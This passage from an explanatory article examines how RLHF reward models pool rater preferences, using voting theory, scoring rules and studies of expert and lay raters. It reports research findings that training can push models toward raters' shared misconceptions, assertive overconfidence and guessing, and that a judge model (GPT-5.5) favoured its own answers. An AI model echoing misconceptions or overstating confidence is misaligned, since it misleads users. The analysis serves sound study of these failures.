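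Treating the shared causes as given makes the votes independent, but it can violate the theorem's competence assumption. Among people who all know the same few things about Pennsylvania, one person's answer carries no further information about another's, but each of them is usually wrong on that question. The encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension. People may well be right more often than not over all questions taken together, but then their errors are correlated, since a question that misleads one of them tends to mislead the others. The correlation disappears for any single question, but on some questions each person is usually wrong.

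A newer jury theorem, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, allows for this by assuming that votes are independent only once the shared facts are fixed. It requires only that voters tend to be competent: an accuracy of 60% must be at least as common as one of 40%, 70% at least as common as 30%, and so on. Larger groups are still more reliable on the whole, but their accuracy levels off below 100%. The limit is the probability that the facts point to the right answer, plus half the probability that they point to neither answer.

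For example, suppose raters are right 70% of the time on nine questions in ten and 30% of the time on the tenth, where a misconception is common. Pooling raises overall accuracy from 66% for one rater to 86% for a majority of 15 and 90% for a very large group. But on the questions with a misconception, accuracy falls from 30% to 5% and then towards zero. The overall figure doesn't show that nearly all of the very large group's errors are on those questions. A weak KL penalty has much the same effect as a large group, because it lets the model move further towards whichever answer most raters favour.

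### The best case for counting raters equally

Condorcet's approach can also be used to defend the Borda rule, and hence the Bradley-Terry reward. Condorcet argued that if voters sometimes err about which option is best, an option that beats every other by a majority is the most likely to be best. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, points out that this isn't strictly true, and that Borda's rule gives a sharper estimate when voters are equally competent and each is right only slightly more than half the time.

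If every pair of answers has received the same number of votes, and each vote is only very slightly more reliable than chance, the answer with the highest Borda score is the most likely to be the best. Suppose the answers have a true order from best to worst, all orders are equally likely beforehand, and each vote on a pair independently matches the true order with probability ½ + ε. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an order given the votes is proportional to w^s, where s is the number of votes that agree with it and w = (½ + ε)/(½ − ε). For very small ε, w^s is approximately 1 + 4εs. The probability that answer a is best is proportional to the sum of this quantity over all orders with a at the top. Votes between two other answers contribute the same total whichever answer is at the top, so the probability depends only on how many votes a has won, which is its Borda score apart from scale.

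In the three-answer example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, six of every ten raters prefer a to b, six prefer a to c, and nine prefer b to c, so a wins both of its majority contests while b has the highest Borda score. Suppose ten raters are judging a matter of fact. Without the approximation, the formula makes b the most likely to be best if each vote is right between 50% and about 53.5% of the time. If votes are more accurate, a is the better choice. With a hundred raters split in the same proportions, the switch comes at about 50.4%, so with many votes, b is the better choice only if each vote is right very slightly more than half the time.

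Equal counting is most defensible under these conditions, because no rater's vote deserves more weight than another's and each is such weak evidence that it makes sense to add them all up. But the argument requires ε to be positive. If ε is negative, meaning raters are right slightly less than half the time, the same algebra makes the answer with the highest Borda score the least likely to be the best. Young's result therefore supports the pooled reward on hard questions where raters are right slightly more than half the time, but gives a reason to distrust the top-scoring answer when raters share a misconception.

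The fit doesn't show which of these cases applies. Suppose 70 of 100 labels favour Philadelphia, and the two cities were equally likely to be the capital beforehand. If every rater is right 60% of the time, Bayes' rule gives log odds of 40 × log(0.6/0.4), or about 16, that Philadelphia is the capital. If every rater is right 30% of the time, the log odds are about 34 that it is not. The Bradley-Terry gap is 0.85 in favour of Philadelphia in both cases, because it estimates how likely a rater is to choose Philadelphia, not how likely Philadelphia is to be the capital.

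### What the reward pays a model to say

Statisticians have long studied how to reward people for reporting their beliefs honestly. A scoring rule scores a stated probability once the outcome is known. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a rule as proper if reporting one's true belief maximises one's expected score.

The Brier score is a standard example. Say a forecaster states a probability h for a claim and receives −(h − 1)² if it is true and −h² if it is false. If the forecaster's credence, meaning the probability they really give the claim, is c, the expected score is

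−c(1 − h)² − (1 − c)h².

Its derivative with respect to h is 2(c − h), which is zero when h = c, so honest reporting gives the highest expected score. The logarithmic rule, which gives a score of log h if the claim is true and log(1 − h) if it is false, has the same property. Some natural-looking rules lack it. For example, if the penalty is the distance between h and the outcome, a forecaster who is 70% sure loses 0.42 on average by saying 70% but only 0.30 by claiming to be certain. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that two rewards recently proposed for training language models to state their confidence aren't proper either, so they don't guarantee that a model's stated confidence will match how often it is right.

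The logistic loss used to fit a Bradley-Terry reward is the logarithmic scoring rule, with a rater's choice as the outcome. The fitted σ(d) equals the pooled share because this loss is lowest when the reward model predicts the raters' choices accurately. The mismatch arises when training uses that accurate prediction about raters as the reward for the language model's answers.

Suppose the model's credence that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania is 99%, and the rater pool is the one with 10% experts. Under a Brier score checked against the facts, the model's expected loss is 0.01 if it reports 99% and 0.40 if it reports 36.5%, the share of raters who choose Harrisburg. The pooled reward doesn't depend on the model's credence, and it is 0.55 higher for "Philadelphia" than for "Harrisburg". If the lay raters were replaced by the ones who are right 55% of the time, the reward would be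 0.36 higher for "Harrisburg", even though neither the capital nor the model's credence had changed.

Checking answers against the facts doesn't by itself make a model honest about its confidence. Many developers train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this reward, a model does best by giving the most probable answer, whatever raters believe. But *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that the reward also encourages guessing when the model is uncertain, since a wrong guess scores the same as admitting ignorance. To address this, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a confidence along with its answer, and adds a proper scoring rule to the reward for correctness.

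With the Brier score, a model that assigns probability c to its answer and reports c honestly has an expected reward of c − c(1 − c) = c². This grows with c, so the model maximizes its expected reward by giving its most probable answer and stating its confidence truthfully. With the logarithmic rule, the model could get more reward for a wrong answer than for an uncertain one. An answer with even chances and an honest report would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. The proof in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* therefore covers only a particular class of proper rules.

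Two scoring rules with the same ideal answer can also produce different models. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained forecasting models with five proper scoring rules on real events whose outcomes were known. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the logarithmic rule was the best calibrated. Differences in overall accuracy were smaller. Properness guarantees that the truth is the best thing to report, but it doesn't determine how closely a given training run will approach that ideal.

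People's judgements can still have a place in such a scheme. Lu and colleagues found that not all proper rules for scoring text agree well with human preferences. They chose the proper rule that came closest to a reference score, such as one given by people. This lets people influence which truthful reports score well without letting them make a false report score best.

All of these methods need an answer key or an outcome to check against, and developers use preference training largely because most prompts have neither. Shapira and colleagues make a similar distinction. A reward that is supposed to check correctness is misspecified if it favours false answers, whereas a preference reward that favours them may be reproducing exactly what the raters chose.

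The knowledge already in the model affects preference training only through the model's starting probabilities. Shapira and colleagues note that training has almost no effect on a model that is already confident regardless of what the user believes. When the penalty is weak, however, that confidence must be very high. With 10% experts and τ = 0.1, the true answer must start at odds of more than 254 to 1, a probability of 99.6%, to remain more likely after training.

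## How do the answers compared and the labelling procedure change the result?

When raters compare more than two answers, a majority can prefer the true answer to each of the others and it can still get only the second-highest reward, because an answer's reward depends on how it does against all the answers that raters see. The result therefore depends partly on which answers raters compare and on how developers turn votes into labels.

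### A majority of experts that loses

In a hypothetical example, a prompt has three possible answers: the truth T, a misconception M and a worse error X. Experts are 55% of the raters, and they rank T first, then M, then X. The other 45% are lay raters, who rank M first, then X, then T. All raters always choose according to their own ranking. If the prompt asks for the capital of Pennsylvania, T could be Harrisburg, M Philadelphia and X Pittsburgh. Lay raters who go by city size would put Harrisburg last, while experts might think Philadelphia a more understandable mistake than Pittsburgh.

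| Answer | Share preferring it to T | Share preferring it to M | Share preferring it to X | Borda score, equal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | (tie) 50% | 55% | 55% | 0.53 |
| M | 45% | (tie) 50% | 100% | 0.65 |
| X | 45% | 0% | (tie) 50% | 0.32 |

T wins a majority of comparisons against each of the other two answers, but M, the misconception, has the highest Borda score, so the fitted reward ranks it first. With X's reward set to zero, the rewards are about 1.52 for M and 0.99 for T. The fitted model predicts that M beats T in 63% of comparisons, but the true figure is 45%.

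M ends up with a higher reward than T because of the comparisons between the two wrong answers, M and X. Experts and lay raters agree that M is better than X, so M wins all of those comparisons, while T wins only 55% of its comparisons with X. Experts raise M's reward each time they correctly mark it as the smaller error.

With a KL penalty of τ = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.53 divides the odds of T against M by about 200. A model that started at 3 to 1 in favour of the truth would end at about 66 to 1 against it. If the same raters had compared only T and M, the gap would have been 0.20 in favour of T, and training would have raised the same starting odds to about 22 to 1.

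*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example about favourite colours with the same structure. Three of five people rank blue first, then red, then green, and the other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Blue beats red three votes to two, but red has seven pairwise wins in total and blue has six.

### How often the worse error comes up

Let x be the share of X among the answers drawn for comparison. Against an opponent drawn from the other two answers, T does 5 percentage points better than M. (Against M, it wins 55% of the time where M would tie with itself, and against T, it ties where M would win 45%.) Against X, it does 45 points worse. The difference in Borda scores is therefore

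B(T) − B(M) = 0.05(1 − x) − 0.45x = 0.05 − 0.5x,

which is zero at x = 0.1. M overtakes T as soon as X makes up more than 10% of the sampled answers. The split between T and M doesn't matter.

If a share e of the raters are experts, the same calculation gives B(T) − B(M) = e − (1 + x)/2. If X never comes up, the truth scores higher only when experts are more than half of the raters, as in the two-answer case. The threshold rises to two thirds if the three answers are equally common, and to three quarters if X is half of the sample.

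The value of x depends on how often the starting model generates X and on any filtering before raters see the answers, and developers don't usually choose it directly. Two developers with identical raters could therefore get opposite rankings of T and M just because one started with a model that makes the worse error more often.

A smaller change in sampling reverses the ranking in an example from Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Half of the raters value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4, and all choose with Bradley-Terry noise. The first two answers are equally common in the sample. When the share of the third answer rises from 0.02 to 0.04, the fit switches from preferring the second answer to preferring the first, with the switch at about 0.037 by the Borda formula. Expected utility ranks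 the second answer higher throughout, at 5 against 4.5. Such a small change is enough because the first two answers are almost tied head to head, at 49.8% to 50.2%. Shirali and colleagues stress that more data doesn't remove the dependence on sampling, even when the data cover every pair.

They also looked for the effect in real opinions, using a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, the Borda score ranked "not too likely" first, although it was each political group's second or third preference. A moderately different sampling distribution put another option first. The researchers had to estimate how much each group valued each option, and they selected the question, so the example illustrates the effect with real data but can't be used to estimate how often rankings of chatbot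 answers would flip.

### When a minority of experts wins

The same mechanism can also favour the true answer, T. Suppose that experts are only 45% of the raters and X is now "I don't know". Experts rank T first, then X, then M, because they prefer no answer to a false one. Lay raters rank M first, then T, then X, because they prefer any answer to none. M beats T by 55% to 45%, but T can still get the higher reward because all raters prefer it to X, while only 55% prefer M to X.

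The scores of T and M have swapped. With equal sampling, T gets 0.65 and M gets 0.53, and T leads whenever X is more than 10% of the sample. In general, T leads in this arrangement when e > (1 − x)/2, so with three equally common answers, the true answer leads if more than a third of the raters are experts.

In both versions, the result depends on which answer the opposing group ranks second. If lay raters rank the truth second, it can score higher than the misconception even when they outnumber the experts. However, adding "I don't know" to the comparisons isn't a reliable remedy. If lay raters ranked it above the truth and experts ranked it below the misconception, it would help M, as X did in the original example.

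### Several wordings of one answer

Language models can express the same answer in many ways, and the number of wordings in the sample affects x. Suppose the sample contains ten wordings each of the truth T and the misconception M and two of X, all equally likely, and raters care only about content. X then has a share of 2/22, or 9%, and T is ahead. Adding a third wording of X raises its share to 13% and puts M ahead, though no rater has changed their mind. Adding eight more wordings of M would then lower the share of X to 9.7% and put T ahead again.

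Voting theorists have long known that adding near-copies of a candidate can change the winner under Borda's rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses that the fitted reward inherits. Halpern and colleagues consider this weakness especially relevant to language models, because generated answers tend to be many paraphrases of a few ideas. Developers can merge exact copies, but near-copies are harder to spot.

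The survey describes a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang. They represent answers as points in a space where similar texts lie close together, and weight each answer by the fraction of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer in the sample. Ten paraphrases of an answer then share roughly the weight that a single version would have had. The researchers proved that with these weights, adding a near-copy barely changes the rewards, provided raters' preferences vary smoothly across the space.

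The weights replace the sampling shares in the Borda formula, so M would still win in the constructed example if the wordings of X together covered more than a tenth of the space. Someone also has to choose the similarity measure. A measure based on wording might treat "The capital is Harrisburg" and "The capital is Philadelphia" as near-copies, though only the first is true.

### Why hedged answers do well

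In the original example, M wins partly because nobody ranks it last. A hedged answer can have the same advantage. For example, M could be "probably Philadelphia, but possibly Harrisburg" and X a flat "Philadelphia". Experts rank the truth first, the hedge second and the flat error last. Lay raters all rank the truth last, but some may rank the hedge first because it sounds careful, while others rank the flat error first because it sounds sure.

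Let s be the fraction of all raters who are lay and prefer the hedge to the flat error. With equal sampling, the hedge has a Borda score of (1.5 + s)/3 and the truth has 1.6/3, so the hedge wins once s exceeds 10%, which is about 22% of the lay raters. If every lay rater preferred the flat error, the hedge would be everyone's second choice and would lose to the truth, 0.50 to 0.53.

Shirali and colleagues call this effect mediocrity promotion. In their example, a third of users strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, against 1 for medium ones, but medium summaries have the highest Borda score. Their lead is tiny, about 0.502 to 0.499, so it would hardly affect training unless the KL penalty were very weak.

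According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, answers that feel like a "safe average" may come from the loss function as well as from deliberate safety tuning. This is a prediction from the Borda theorem, and hedged answers may also win because raters reasonably reward caution. A hedged answer gives the user less information than the experts had when the question is one that experts can settle.

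### What experts gain and risk by misreporting

Experts in the original example could make the true answer, T, rank first by misreporting their preference between the two errors, X and M. If they all claim to prefer X to M, the share of raters choosing M over X falls from 100% to 45%, and the Borda scores become 0.53 for T, 0.50 for X and 0.47 for M. T still ranks first if only some experts misreport, as long as they make up more than 35% of all raters, or about 64% of the experts.

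This tactic is risky because X is now close behind T, and lay raters prefer X to T. If lay raters respond by claiming to prefer X to M as well, X wins every comparison with M, its score rises to 0.65, and the answer the experts consider worst comes first. Honest lay raters can't do any more to help M against T, because they already rank M first and T last.

Raters in RLHF would find such tactics hard to coordinate, since each sees only a few answers and doesn't know how others vote. False labels may also do damage on other prompts, because the network would learn that an error like X is better than one like M and might apply this there. But raters who know how the reward works still have an incentive to label falsely, and this incentive falls on the people whose honest labels are most useful.

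### Taking a majority vote first

Developers can collect several votes on each pair and record only the winner. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this and treat the size of the majority as noise. If the recorded winner is always the population's majority choice and all pairs count equally, the fitted reward ranks answers by how many pairwise majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. In the original example, T wins two contests, M wins one and X wins none, so the truth ranks first.

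This also removes the dependence on x in the example. Once every label favours T over both M and X, no mixture of opponents can put M ahead of T. The same holds for any answer that a majority of raters prefers to each of the others.

If three randomly chosen raters vote on each pair, their majority favours T over M only 57.5% of the time, compared with 55% for a single rater. The threshold for x rises only from 10% to 15%, so M still wins when the three answers are equally common. By the same formula, T would need panels of at least 19 raters to win in that case.

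Majority labels also discard the information that helped the minority of experts. In the "I don't know" example, M beats both T and X by 55% to 45%, so Copeland's rule ranks the misconception first, whereas raw labels ranked the truth first. When 70% of raters are wrong on a two-answer question, raw labels give the false answer a lead of 0.85, while a perfect majority vote gives it an unbounded lead. So voting first improves the result only when most raters are right about each pair that matters.

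### When each pair has one rater

Many datasets have only one label per comparison. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice despite failing several standard tests from voting theory. They assume that, for each prompt, exactly one rater labels each possible pair of answers, and that different raters may label different pairs. The recorded share of raters who prefer one answer to the other is then always 0 or 1.

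They prove that if one answer wins all its recorded comparisons, the fit ranks it first, and that if the recorded labels form a complete ranking without cycles, the fit reproduces it. The fit can still fail in other cases, such as when the labels on three answers form a cycle. The three answers then tie, even though the only label on each pair favours one of them.

This result agrees with the Borda theorem when each answer's reward can vary freely, every pair appears exactly once and all pairs have the same weight. The Borda score then counts an answer's recorded wins, and so does Copeland's rule, because the single vote on each pair decides the majority. However, Xiao and colleagues' result describes the preferences recorded in the dataset, whereas the Borda theorem with unlimited labels describes those of the population that raters come from.

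Suppose each pair in the original example is labelled by one rater, drawn at random separately for that pair. T wins both its comparisons 30% of the time, M wins both of its comparisons 45% of the time, and in the remaining 25% the labels form a cycle and the answers tie. The fit reproduces whichever labels it gets, but M, the misconception, is more likely to come first than T, the truth, even though most raters know that M is wrong.

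If one rater ranks all three answers to a prompt, as in the InstructGPT data, that rater's favourite comes first, so T wins 55% of the time. This doesn't help T when a network learns from many similar prompts and can't tell which ones went to experts, because its rewards then tend to reflect the average labels, which are the pooled shares in the table. Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour largely incidental, a result of saving money on labels. They recommend that developers who collect several labels per pair use majority votes.

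### Close answers and hidden differences

So far, M has gained from real disagreement between groups. A wrong ranking can also arise when the majority is right about every pair and nobody holds a misconception, if some differences are harder to notice than others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. For example, two essays may be equally good, or one may contain a serious error that takes an hour to find. Raters may split almost evenly in both cases, and a Bradley-Terry fit would then give the two essays similar rewards.

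In Xing's model, the log odds that a rater chooses the first answer are

b + α·Δ,

where Δ is the difference in value that a rater would see after careful study. The factor α, which is never negative, measures how much of this difference comes through in a quick judgement. The term b is a tendency to choose one answer for other reasons, such as its format. (Xing writes β for α, which differs from rater reliability because it can vary from one comparison to the next.) If b is zero, a difference of 0.1 with α = 1 and a difference of 2 with α = 0.05 both give log odds of 0.1, or a 52.5% share for the better answer.

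Lay raters who can't tell which answer is right have an α near zero, while a shared misconception would have to appear in b. Xing proves that the shares alone can't separate the three quantities, because for any proposed set of rewards, some choice of b reproduces the data exactly. Even if b is zero and α is known, the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows in proportion to 1/α² when α is small, so halving a small α quadruples the number of labels needed.

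The example in which every majority is right has three answers, A, B and C, with true values of 2, 1 and 0. The log odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. Raters therefore find it easy to see that B is better than C but hard to see that A is better than C, although A's lead over C is twice as large as B's. If all pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards are about 2.67ε for A, 3.33ε for B and zero for C, so B comes first. At ε = 0.4, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, while B wins 88% of its comparisons with C. The Borda scores are then 0.57 for A and 0.59 for B.

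B benefits from easy wins over C, just as the misconception M did from its wins over X. A reliable majority vote on each pair would correct the ranking here, but it would need many raters because the majorities in favour of A are small.

Xing looked for signs of this in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. If each model had a single underlying score, the log odds around any closed loop of models would add up to zero. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes reduced the dataset from 57,477 comparisons among 64 models to 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

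Any set of scores leaves at least 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained, measured by sum of squares. In votes simulated from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model, chance alone produced 2.5% on average, and less than 1% of simulations reached 4.2%. So a single score per model comes close to explaining the votes, but doesn't fully explain them. Using one lost about 0.0034 bits per comparison, some of it due to sampling noise.

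The test can't show that limited attention caused the misfit, because the votes come from many people and prompts, and ordinary disagreement could produce the same pattern. The evidence also weakens when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The items compared are whole models, so the result doesn't show whether a false answer beat a true one.

A second dataset gives more direct evidence that people differ in how clearly they perceive the same difference. Twenty-five participants made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The true difference was known, and its effect on the log odds varied sixfold between participants. The size of the difference could be inferred from response times, but hardly at all from the choices. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when they differed most. Judging angles is much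 simpler than judging a chatbot's answers, but annotation platforms usually record response times already.

### Reward models that can't score every answer freely

In the examples above, each answer has its own separately fitted reward. When the reward instead depends on features that many answers share, the fitted reward can rank two answers in the opposite order from every rater.

Suppose a model that scores answers about state capitals has only one adjustable number, a bonus for naming the state's largest city. Each of ten prompts compares the largest city with a smaller one, and every rater chooses the capital, which is the largest city on nine prompts and the smaller city on the tenth. If all ten prompts have the same number of labels, the best-fitting bonus is log 9, or about 2.2. The model therefore scores the largest city higher on the tenth prompt too, although every rater rejected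 it there.

That toy model fails because it can't represent what the raters know. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a weighted sum of fixed features can fail in the same way even when, for each rater, some choice of weights reproduces that rater's ranking. The pooled fit can also miss a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even when some choice of weights would produce it. The result holds for the Bradley-Terry loss and many other convex losses, even when all pairs are compared equally often.

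In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) find that richer features reduce one part of the excess loss but can increase another. The first part comes from treating different answers as if they were the same. The second comes from cyclic preferences, which no single score can fit, and richer features can expose more of these cycles. In experiments on synthetic data and on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A richer model could in principle ignore the extra features, so the rise beyond that level presumably reflects limited data or imperfect fitting. The loss measures only how well the reward predicts raters' choices, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean more accurate answers.

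Majority labels solve only part of the problem. Ge and colleagues show that these labels let a linear reward reproduce a consistent majority ranking whenever its features allow. But they prove that any linear method that uses only the majority's choice on each pair must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. Xiao and colleagues' guarantees for majority labels escape this limit because they assume each answer's reward can be set independently. Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, leximax Copeland, which fills the ranking from the top with the answers that win the most majority contests, as far as the features and any unanimous preferences allow.

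A 2026 reply keeps the Bradley-Terry loss. Dong and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy showed how a suitable reweighting of the comparisons can make the fit respect both unanimous preferences and consistent majority rankings. The failures that Ge and colleagues found therefore come from the standard weighting, and developers could avoid them while still using a single reward. In the original T, M and X example, respecting the majority ranking would put the truth first. But where most raters hold the misconception, the reward would have to rank the misconception above the truth.

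## What do studies show about raters' knowledge and the rewards learned from them?

The formulas so far show what happens when most raters are wrong, but not how often this occurs. Researchers have measured how often a majority gets facts wrong, and a few have asked experts and lay raters to judge the same model answers. Much less work has tested whether a reward fitted to people's choices repeats their factual mistakes.

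### How often most people are wrong

In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) had 376 US citizens, recruited online, each judge the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true and half false. One claim dated the first handheld digital calculator to the 1960s. Participants had 20 seconds per claim and answered by clicking on a scale from 0% to 100%. They gave 451,200 ratings in total.

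A single person was right about 62% of the time, counting any probability on the correct side of 50% as right. The majority of ten or more people was right on close to 70% of the claims. If each person had an independent 62% chance of being right on every claim, a majority of 11 would be right 80% of the time and a majority of 101 more than 99% of the time. The real majority levels off far below that because some claims mislead most people. For example, if people were right 74% of the time on seven claims in ten and 35% of the time on the other three, that would produce both observed figures.

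So the majority was wrong on about three claims in ten. If developers turned each claim into a choice between a true and a false answer, and raters chose as these participants did, a Bradley-Terry reward with a separately fitted score for each answer would rank the false answer higher for those claims.

This rate isn't an estimate of how often raters hold misconceptions about what users ask a chatbot, because the researchers wrote the claims and an easier set would have given a lower rate. The participants had a median age of 25, weren't a representative sample, and had almost no time to look anything up. Stinson and colleagues report overall accuracy but not which claims the majority missed. Some may be firmly held misconceptions, like the one about Philadelphia, and others may be obscure claims on which most people happened to guess the same way.

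Using people's stated confidence corrects some of the majority's errors. Averaging the probabilities given by ten people was right about 73% of the time, and averaging those of 100 people about 75%. Averaging the log odds, which gives more influence to people who are nearly certain, was right about 77% of the time with 50 or more ratings, making about a quarter fewer errors than the majority vote. Methods that also learned how accurate each person was reached about 83%. A click on the better of two answers doesn't record how confident the rater was, so a reward fitted to clicks can't use that information.

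Confidence helps only if people who know the answer are surer than people who don't. They were surer on average over the 1,200 claims, but Prelec and colleagues found almost no difference in confidence on the Philadelphia question. Confidence may therefore help least on questions that the majority gets wrong.

The data also show that people's errors overlap. If each person had independent evidence, the right way to combine their judgements would be to add their log odds. When Stinson and colleagues did this, the combined probabilities were far too extreme, as one would expect if many participants relied on the same few facts.

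### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

General-knowledge claims are simpler than a chatbot's answers, which raters may prefer for many reasons besides truth. To see whether expertise changes those preferences, researchers need experts and non-experts to label the same answers, and a record of who gave each label, which few datasets have. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tried four datasets and had to drop two, one because it had a single participant per conversation and the other because it contained only combined scores.

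The most useful dataset was MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025), a reward modelling paper that uses the same data, describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Jha's main analysis covers the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The crowdworkers and experts gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, counting "tie" as a label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

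Random variation among equally knowledgeable raters could produce a figure close to the 9.2%, so that figure is not clear evidence of an effect of expertise. Suppose that each pair has one answer that every rater, expert or not, independently picks 82% of the time, and that there are no ties. A team of two raters then agrees on that answer with a probability of 0.67 and on the other with a probability of 0.03. If two such teams are each unanimous, they pick opposite answers about 9% of the time. An 82% rate is realistic, since the agreement among the InstructGPT contractors implied splits of about 84 to 16.

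Jha's second dataset makes this explanation more plausible. It compared the creators of the MT-Bench benchmark with experts they had recruited, rather than with ordinary crowdworkers. The two groups named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items, almost the same rate as experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref. To isolate the effect of expertise, a study would have to check whether experts disagree with crowdworkers more often than with a second group of experts on the same pairs.

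The two experts who labelled each pair in MultiPref also disagreed often, giving different labels 50.1% of the time. Because of these splits, the share of reversals across the whole dataset ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one settles a divided vote. The low figure comes from treating every divided vote as a tie. This keeps the same 265 or so reversals as the main analysis but divides them by all 10,461 pairs. MultiPref has no answer key, so we can't tell from these figures which group was right.

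Rankings of whole models can hide the disagreement. Jha ranked the six models by expert labels and by crowd labels and got the same order. That was partly luck, since Jha estimates that the same differences between the groups would change the order of a ten-model ranking 86% of the time. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so even a stable ranking wouldn't show that it would learn the same reward from both groups. Jha expects reward models to inherit the disagreement but didn't train any.

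Three open-weight language models used as judges also agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha first attributed this to noisier expert labels, but withdrew the explanation because it predicted the largest gap for the most consistent judge, which had the smallest. The cause is still unknown. A developer who replaces raters with such a judge might still reproduce some of the crowd's preferences.

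### Medicine and emotional support

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians enter their own questions, see answers from two randomly chosen models and pick the answer they prefer. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. They gave reasons for 153 of those votes, and about a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, while only about a fifth concerned accuracy.

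Even experts often choose an answer for reasons other than its truth, though not necessarily because they overlook errors. When both answers are correct, they can choose only on detail and presentation, and one clinician rejected an answer because it described a structure that wasn't in the image. But the share of experts who pick the true answer, qE in the mixture formula, depends on what they care about as well as what they know. Wu and colleagues contrast their voters with the lay users of Chatbot Arena, but the two groups wrote different prompts and saw different models, so differences between the two rankings can't be attributed to medical knowledge alone.

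Chatbot Arena has an expert ranking, which LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes as covering only the hardest prompts from expert users. Comparing it with the general ranking shows how models perform on harder questions, but not how lay raters would have voted on the answers the experts judged.

Language models haven't proved a reliable substitute for specialists. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) gave frontier models the same questions and pairs of answers that clinical specialists had judged. The models generally agreed with the specialists on which tool was best but not on the order of the others. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and its ratings correlated slightly negatively with the specialists' (−0.2). Combining several models didn't help, and the average correlation was still −0.07.

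The most direct comparison of individual expert and lay judgements is about emotional support. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) measured how much raters agreed on whether an AI's reply soothed the user, reframed the problem or endorsed the user's view. On its scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Who is compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
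| Two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Two lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Average lay rating and average expert rating | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Individual lay raters barely agreed with one another, but their averages were moderately close to the experts'. This would be expected if much of the lay disagreement was random error, which averaging reduces. The remaining gap could come from random error left in the averages or from a view that lay raters share and experts don't. The expert comparisons cover only 60 replies, and judging support is a different skill from knowing facts.

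### Confident wording hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark errors in 900 model outputs and another to rate the same outputs for overall quality from 1 to 5. The outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Refusals lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A reward fitted to overall preferences would therefore penalise a false statement only weakly, even if raters noticed it.

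Raters also seem to infer errors from their general impression of an answer. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant but no less likely to be true. The crowdworkers marked these answers as factually wrong more often, even though the instructions were to judge truth regardless of the request.

In a second experiment, the researchers told models to answer either cautiously or assertively, and hid this instruction from the raters. They then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, treating their own labels as the expert standard. Crowdworkers underestimated how often answers contained factual errors and how often they misreported information from the prompt. In ordinary answers, they underestimated one rate by 11 percentage points and the other by 16. These gaps grew to 17 and 22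 points respectively in assertive answers, and shrank to 8 and 5 in cautious ones.

Crowdworkers thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, perhaps because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Raters who judge partly on accuracy could therefore prefer the less accurate style. This error is also shared among raters, but it comes from the tone of the answers rather than from a belief about the subject.

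Assertive answers also got higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Llama 2 13B, which had gone through RLHF, was more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that preference training makes models more assertive. It is only preliminary because the models also differed in other ways. Their expert standard also has a weakness, because the people who labelled the errors were testing the hypothesis. The models date from 2023, and current ones may make errors that are harder to spot.

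### Training against people's judgements

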